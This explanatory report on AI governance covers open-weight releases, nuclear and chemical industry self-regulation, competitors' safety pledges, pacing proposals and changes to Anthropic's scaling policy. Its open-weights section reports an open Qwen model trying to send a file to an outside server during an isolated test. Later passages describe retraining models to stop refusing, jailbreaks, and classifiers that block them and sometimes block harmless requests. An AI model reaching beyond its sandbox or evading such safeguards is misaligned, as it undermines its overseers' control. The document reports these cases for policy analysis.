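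Terraform's open license protected its users much more than it restrained HashiCorp. The company could not withdraw the versions it had already published, so users could keep using and developing them. But the prospect of a fork did not stop HashiCorp from closing new versions, and IBM later bought the company for $6.4 billion.

A fork also needs people who can continue the work, and the firms behind OpenTofu could pay programmers to do it. People who download an AI model can retrain it for their own purposes, but few can afford the computing power to train a successor. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, and suggests that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. A customer who leaves a closed developer for an open model therefore gives up some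 months of progress, and falls further behind every month if the open model's developer stops publishing.

### What outsiders can check in a model's weights

Model weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to see what the model will do, as a programmer can with source code. But anyone with enough computing power can test a downloaded model without asking the company.

In October 2026 Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Cohere sells competing models, so it had a reason to publicize a fault in Alibaba's. But others can download the model and try to reproduce the result. Alibaba also had no power to block publication, whereas OpenAI could have blocked publication of METR's evaluation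 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The product people use may differ from the weights they can download. Alibaba's cloud version of Qwen3.8-Max adds several features to the published weights, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Testing the published weights therefore does not fully test the cloud version.

### A release that nobody can recall

If the heater maker discovers that the casing overheats, it can recall the heaters it sold but not the ones other factories built from its drawings. It also can't make those factories fit a better thermostat.

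A company that runs a model on its own computers can close an attacker's account, add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. These measures don't affect someone who has downloaded the weights, and that person can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organizations in 14 countries. Hackers also misuse closed models, but the companies running those models can cut them off.

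Publishing weights shows very convincingly that a company won't keep a technology to itself, because the company can't reverse the release. The release is more final than the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, who could pay the third party to cancel it.

Supporters of open release see a greater danger in closed models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August 2026 that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence, and that giving more people access to advanced models would prevent this (Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). His argument is a good answer to the fear that a company will abuse its power, but not to the fear that a stranger will abuse the model. Abuse by strangers becomes more worrying as models become more capable. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, one malicious user in a million might be too many.

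An open developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have, so it has to reduce the danger before release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. That was still more than twice the 33.3% solved by Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3.

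Moonshot aimed not to extend what freely available models can do. By its own measure it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. But if every careful developer uses the most dangerous open model as its baseline, the least careful developer determines how dangerous all their models can be.

### From OpenAI's founding promise to gpt-oss

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote privately to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI had named no model or date in its original promise, so outsiders could not point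 to a moment when the company broke it.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company published only a small version, with about 8% of the full model's parameters, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

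Releasing GPT-2 in stages let OpenAI watch for trouble while it could still withhold the larger versions. But in August two young researchers published their own model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, so waiting much longer would have achieved little. Some critics thought OpenAI's warnings about the model were publicity. *Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, rogue behaviour, and rising capex* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who traced an OpenAI "messaging campaign" back to GPT-2.

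OpenAI then became much more closed. It offered GPT-3 through a paid service in 2020, and in 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. It returned to open language models on August 5, 2025, with gpt-oss, which Hugging Face covered the same day in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). In July, Sam Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back".

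For those tests, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on biological threat tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Neither did as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. The biology copy was slightly more capable than existing open models.

OpenAI could test gpt-oss only against the retraining methods it knew in 2025. If attackers later find a better method, OpenAI can retest a closed model and withdraw it, but gpt-oss will remain available whatever a new test shows.

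### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Meta built its reputation in AI on its open Llama models, then turned to closed ones after reorganizing its AI work. It published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop, in August 2026 and the much larger Muse Spark Open on October 15, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta gave the larger model extra safety training because users can modify it, and said the model passed release criteria based on the company's own safety framework (Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026)).

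Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta can therefore support open release and still decide whether to release each model openly.

On August 12, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had opened a model in its top class. But on November 16 it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model and promised open weights only for smaller versions (Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*). As with Terraform, people who have the older version can keep using it.

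Moonshot AI made a more specific promise on October 23, when it announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it would release the full weights by November 4. It published them on that date, and anyone could check that it had kept its word. But if Moonshot had found a serious danger in those twelve days, the promise would have put it under pressure to go ahead with a release it could not undo.

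The licenses differ in how easily another company can take over as supplier. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT license, which lets anyone host the model and charge for it. Under Meta's license, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot sets a similar condition. The large cloud companies best placed to replace Meta or Moonshot as supplier therefore need that company's consent.

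Chinese developers also have to consider their government. In October, China proposed restricting exports of the weights of some of its largest and highest-ranked models. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Because of these provisions, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought people had overreacted to the draft. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

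Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max because of the draft rules, or because it worried about misuse. It removed data on attack skills from the model's training, which suggests some such worry. But keeping its flagship closed is also good for business, since customers have to buy access from Alibaba.

### Publishing tests, tools and proofs instead

A company can give outsiders a way to check its claims without publishing the weights. The heater maker could keep its drawings private but publish its test method and thermostat design.

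| What the company publishes | What outsiders can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Test, run and change the model without permission | The company can't recall them or force an update |
| Safety tests | Repeat the measurements on any model they can use | Developers can train models to pass them |
| A safety standard | Look for lax requirements, or adopt the standard | It doesn't show whether the company complies |
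| Safety tools, such as filters | Look for flaws, and protect other models | Attackers can study the tools too |
| A machine-checkable proof | Confirm that software has a stated property | It covers only that property |

Publishing tests, standards, tools or proofs does not let a customer replace the company, so it does little about high prices or neglect. But the company can still withdraw a dangerous model. Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. For example, the answers to a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would also help someone make one.

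A machine-checkable proof is a mathematical argument whose every step a program can verify, so readers don't have to trust the company that wrote it. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to several compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Every compiler translated some programs incorrectly. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved most of its translation steps correct, and the researchers found errors only in the parts the proof did not cover.

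No one has found a way to state "will not help build a weapon" precisely enough to prove it of a large AI model. A company could instead prove something about the ordinary software around the model, for example that nobody can copy the weights unless two people approve. Outsiders would still need to know that the company was running the software it had proved correct, which an embedded evaluator could check.

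## Can companies in one industry hold each other to a standard?

Few people outside the industry have the skills to check a company's software or AI model. Engineers at other companies do, and their employers have a reason to check, because a disaster at one company may hurt the others. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Bhopal in 1984, the American nuclear and chemical industries each promised to police their own companies, but they went about it very differently.

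### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

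By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of the about 55 American companies with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute's first decade or so in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title reflects the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

INPO sends a team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. They spend two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work, and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is stricter than the law. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

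The public never sees the grades, but INPO's president reads them out to the chief executives, company by company, at a yearly conference. An executive with a poor grade has to sit among people who would also suffer from an accident at one of his plants, and who know his business too well to accept excuses.

The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company expelled from INPO could find it hard to keep operating.

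Confidentiality makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also keeps people living near a plant from finding out its grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, so the public has to trust the industry, the commission, or both.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

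Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO had repeatedly told the company's managers that the plant was badly run, and they had done little about it. On March 31, 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after receiving a report that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. Investigators learned that some had also played video games.

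INPO's president, Zack Pate, then bypassed the managers and wrote to the company's directors in January 1988. He blamed senior management for the breakdown and called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's chief executive and its president both left within months. The commission kept the plant closed for about two years.

This sequence is the best evidence of where INPO's influence comes from. His peers' disapproval and a shared interest in avoiding accidents had not moved the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, but the shutdown did, because it cost his company a great deal of money every day. After that, INPO's judgment mattered much more, since the directors needed to convince both the industry and the commission that the plant had changed. Still, the commission's own inspectors at Peach Bottom had missed the sleeping operators until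 someone spoke up.

American plants became much more reliable over the same years. The typical reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none by 2009. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every utility was a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Reliable plants also sell more electricity, so utilities would have had a reason to improve even without INPO.

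INPO's inspections have missed serious problems as well. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught it.

### What Responsible Care changed

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program that began in Canada. Members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely.

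Each member judged its own progress and reported it to the association. Nobody inspected the factories to check the reports. The association could expel a company that fell short, but it is not known to have expelled any for this in the program's first decade.

Researchers could test the program because many chemical companies never joined, and because Congress responded to Bhopal by making factories report their toxic releases. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow some 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. They compared each factory's releases, weighted by how poisonous they were, with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and on some measures more slowly.

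Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After correcting for members having chosen to join, they found that membership in the self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. One possible reason is that membership reassured neighbors and regulators, who then put less pressure on the plants.

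The same two economists found a very different effect on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. Their method relied on regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed some companies to join, and assumed that this pressure did not itself affect accidents. That assumption is open to doubt, because a company under scrutiny for pollution may also check its equipment more carefully. If both results are right, a natural explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from a toxic release falls on other people. A shared code may help companies take precautions that already serve their own interests but have little effect on other precautions.

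The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. Members could combine this with certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also requires outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others. This suggests that audits can help even when nobody publishes the results. But those facilities had volunteered for certification. Companies that must accept an audit to stay in their trade association may make less effort, and they still hire the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

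### Why the two industries turned out differently

Companies in both industries shared a fate, so that can't be the whole explanation. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and all of them had to comply with the new reporting law. A shared reputation may even encourage free riding, since a company that cuts corners still benefits from the others' good reputation.

The number of companies in the industry mattered more. INPO could inspect every company in its industry, and the chief executives knew each other and could all meet in one room. The chemical association had fewer than 200 members in an industry of well over a thousand companies, and they made everything from paint to pesticides. A code that fits all of them has to be fairly general.

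The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by the state, so an engineer from one company could study another's mistakes without threatening its sales. Chemical companies compete for customers, and a rival allowed inside a factory to review its safety practices might also learn things that would help it compete.

Expulsion worked as a threat in nuclear power because an insurer and a regulator backed it. An expelled chemical company lost only its membership and a logo. The two industries differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed, but Peach Bottom makes it hard to believe that INPO could have managed without the commission.

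### AI companies as each other's inspectors

AI companies have tried peer inspection on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, found faults, and published the results. But neither could look inside the other company, and a company whose models did badly faced no penalty.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, went further in its written terms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the accord and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The heads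 of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI companies under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All, about 55 at first | Fewer than 200 of well over 1,000 | Six |
| Who inspects | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Each company judges itself | An internal team and an outside auditor |
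| Who sees the results | The other chief executives | The trade association | A committee of the company's own board |
| Cost of expulsion | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of membership | No procedure for expulsion |
| Regulator | Can close a plant | Can fine a plant and enforce its permits | The accord adds no requirements |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Self-policing is easier with only six signatories than it was in the chemical industry, and the auditors are an improvement on the early years of Responsible Care. But the accord lacks the part of INPO's system that made executives most uncomfortable, because Google's chief executive will not hear OpenAI's audit read out. The accord also doesn't include Chinese developers.

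### Anthropic's promises that depend on its competitors

A company can also decide on its own to link its conduct to that of its competitors. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the February 2026 version, arguing that a company pausing alone could leave the lead to less careful developers. It replaced the pledge with three conditional commitments, set out in an appendix to the policy.

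Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed to meet that requirement, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

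The second commitment applies when others have caught up but are behaving well. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Under the third commitment, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

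These promises leave a large gap. Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and Anthropic and one competitor are careful but the third company is not. If Anthropic is not in the lead, neither of the first two commitments requires it to wait, because its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. A race would also be most dangerous in this situation. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with the company.

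Anthropic also decides whether the conditions are met, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgment. A company that wants to go ahead can always find a reason to doubt a competitor's safety case. Embedded evaluators who work at several companies could reduce this problem if their contracts let them tell one company whether another's safety argument is sound. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and an assignment at OpenAI, but each company controls what METR may disclose about it.

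The commitments are useful because they let a company say in advance that it will be careful if its competitors are. Those competitors then have less reason to fear that being careful will make them lose the race. The effect depends on several companies making such promises and on each believing the others.

### When pledges work in a model of a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when pledges between competitors change how the competitors act. In the model, two teams race for a large prize. In every round, a team can take precautions, or skip them to work faster and risk a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

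In a simple example, two teams race for a prize of 10,000, which a careful team needs 100 rounds to win. A careless team works 1.5 times as fast but has, say, a 50% chance of disaster. The example leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way because they make little difference. Two careful teams share the prize and earn 50 each per round. Two careless teams finish in two-thirds of the time but have a 50% chance of losing everything, so they average 37.5 each per round. A careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so it averages 75 per round, while the careful team gets nothing.

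Each team therefore does better by being careless, which earns it 75 instead of 50 if the other team is careful, and 37.5 instead of nothing if the other is careless. But both end up worse off than if they had both been careful. With this speed advantage, the two teams together do better with precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%, but the model's teams still drift into carelessness at any risk below about 78%. In general, if a careless team works *s* times as fast as a careful one, teams drift into carelessness against their joint interest when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

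Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. If a team breaks the pledge, either the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that slows the other down also slows itself a little. In the simulations, teams copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the researchers looked at which strategies became common.

In the lower part of the range where precautions are worthwhile but teams are tempted to skip them, the most common strategy was to pledge to take precautions, keep the pledge if the other team also made it, and punish the other team if it broke its pledge. In the upper part, teams were mostly careful without pledging. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the team it punished, some teams pledged and then raced anyway. Punishment by an institution gave similar results.

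The pledge works partly because teams that promise to be careful still race against a team that refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no easy win. Anthropic's second commitment has the same logic, but Anthropic and its competitors can't slow each other down if one of them breaks its word. In the model, a cheated team also always learns that the other side cheated, whereas an AI company may not.

Han and colleagues found that pledges had another advantage over punishing every careless team, which at low risk held back fast work that they considered good for everyone. But "everyone" here means the two teams, because in the model the careless team loses its own winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would be people outside the race, and precautions would be worth taking at risks much lower than 33%. The researchers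 also modeled mainly two teams. In their earlier work with more teams, the range in which companies voluntarily choose caution disappeared.

### Two proposals to set the pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, while Trump dismissed the call, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed plans within hours of each other.

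Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt good practices because their competitors do. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This peer pressure works through the job market and needs no agreement between companies, but it only applies to practices that job candidates know and care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to lead on safety by building the best models also prompts others to build faster.

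Amodei no longer relies on this alone. He welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. He therefore wants a law, limited to the companies with the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

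- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
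- An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could pass them only if its safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without people taking part. Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference between 14 days and 60 shows how long a company thinks it can wait when acting alone. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, which the company can end at any time.

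Some critics consider even the legal version too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has backed would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than its chief executive's essay of what the company will accept, and its response to the next strong bill will be a fair test of Bullock's doubt.

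Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, prefer standards that companies agree on. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. They complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and say that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

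The proposal has the same weakness as early Responsible Care. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman himself called it a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

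### A yardstick for capability

Companies can't keep to a shared limit unless they can all measure it the same way. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word in a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its perplexity is lower when it gives higher probabilities, on average, to the words that actually come next. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, while one that typically gives it one in five has a perplexity of five.

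Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, and a company can calculate it without designing a new exam each year. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.

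Companies could also game the measure. A company close to the limit would want its model to look less capable. If it chose its own test texts, it could pick ones the model predicts badly.

A more serious problem is that a limit on perplexity could push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. A cap on perplexity would restrict only the first stage, so a company that had reached the cap could keep making its model more capable through the second while its perplexity stayed the same. Using other evaluations as well, as OpenAI proposes, would help only if those also had limits. Still, even a flawed measure would let competitors compare their models. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, and Amodei welcomed the metric as a step toward a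 common measure of capability, according to Diario TI.

### Would a shared slowdown be legal?

If six heater makers agreed to hold back their new models until all of them had passed a stricter fire test, children might be safer. But until then customers couldn't buy a new model from a competitor, and the makers could keep selling their old ones without lowering prices. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

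Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Uncertainty about the law can also make companies wary of discussing things they are allowed to discuss. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

The government could exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law, but that would be risky. Competitors who may legally discuss how fast to release their models could also use those discussions to protect their profits, or write a standard that only they can meet. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wiring through buildings, packed a fire safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against allowing plastic conduit. A plastic conduit maker won an antitrust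 judgment over the vote, and the Supreme Court let it stand.

AI companies could copy most of what INPO does with less legal difficulty. They could report incidents to each other, inspect each other's safeguards and have the results read out before all their chief executives without agreeing on when to release anything. Regulators could issue guidance on how to do this without discussing prices or product plans. An agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model is much closer to what the law forbids. If a statute imposed the wait instead, as Amodei proposes, the companies would not need to agree on it.

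## What did AI companies do when their own safety promises became costly?

Until a law imposes such a wait, each AI company decides whether to keep a safety promise that has become costly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all faced this choice. Anthropic's record is the easiest to study because it publishes every version of its policy.

A company can be careful for reasons unrelated to its promise. If the heater maker stops selling a model the day after one sets fire to a house, the fire probably explains the decision better than the 70°C limit on the company's website. Pressure from a government or fear of losing customers could have the same effect. A written rule is the main reason for a company's caution only when the company makes a sacrifice that the rule requires and that it had no other reason to make.

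### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model with more dangerous abilities needed stronger protections. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than it could put those protections in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

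Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give early warning, with a safety margin of about sixfold. If a test gave that warning and the next level's protections were not ready, training would stop. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them.

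Anthropic left itself two ways to get out of its safety commitments. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the company expected most changes to be incremental. It could also loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

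Anthropic told the British government the same thing in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it described the policy as one "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### How the escape clause widened

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a much broader one, as GovAI points out. Under the new clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

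This reversed the 2023 footnote, because a careless competitor was now enough. Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote too, and left it out of its list of the version's most notable changes, where it said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the list would not have learned that the commitment had become conditional.

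Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy after finding that it had not fully followed them. It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It dropped the margin because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. By then it had described the abilities that would require ASL-4 protections, but not the protections themselves.

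The company had a plausible technical reason for each change and made none of them in response to an incident or a government demand. But the changes also served its commercial interest by making the policy less likely to stop a training run.

### ASL-3 and the insider amendment

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic science background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy therefore required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic had not established that it had.

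ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security. The deployment standard requires the company to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Anthropic's main defense was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. In a test Anthropic published in January 2025, an early version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by about 24%.

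The security standard protects model weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some of the company's own staff. Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees for security and related work. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need longer to copy them and security staff would have more time to notice.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed this standard so that it no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all insiders compromised by a foreign state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

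Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a stolen model to give large numbers of people dangerous help. That is probably true, but a single employee who copied the weights could publish them for everyone. Anthropic had also rewritten part of the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the old version on May 22.

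Still, the written policy is the best explanation for the protections that Anthropic did adopt. No accident had forced it to install the classifiers, which cost money and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The company could have released the model without them and argued that nobody had proved it dangerous.

The protections also had a gap. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractor platforms for almost a year. Its 2023 policy had specified automated detection and at least 30 days of logs for internal use of ASL-3 models, including for training. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a broader requirement for access controls and monitoring. Staff checking the platforms against the 2023 requirements might have found the gap sooner.

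### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

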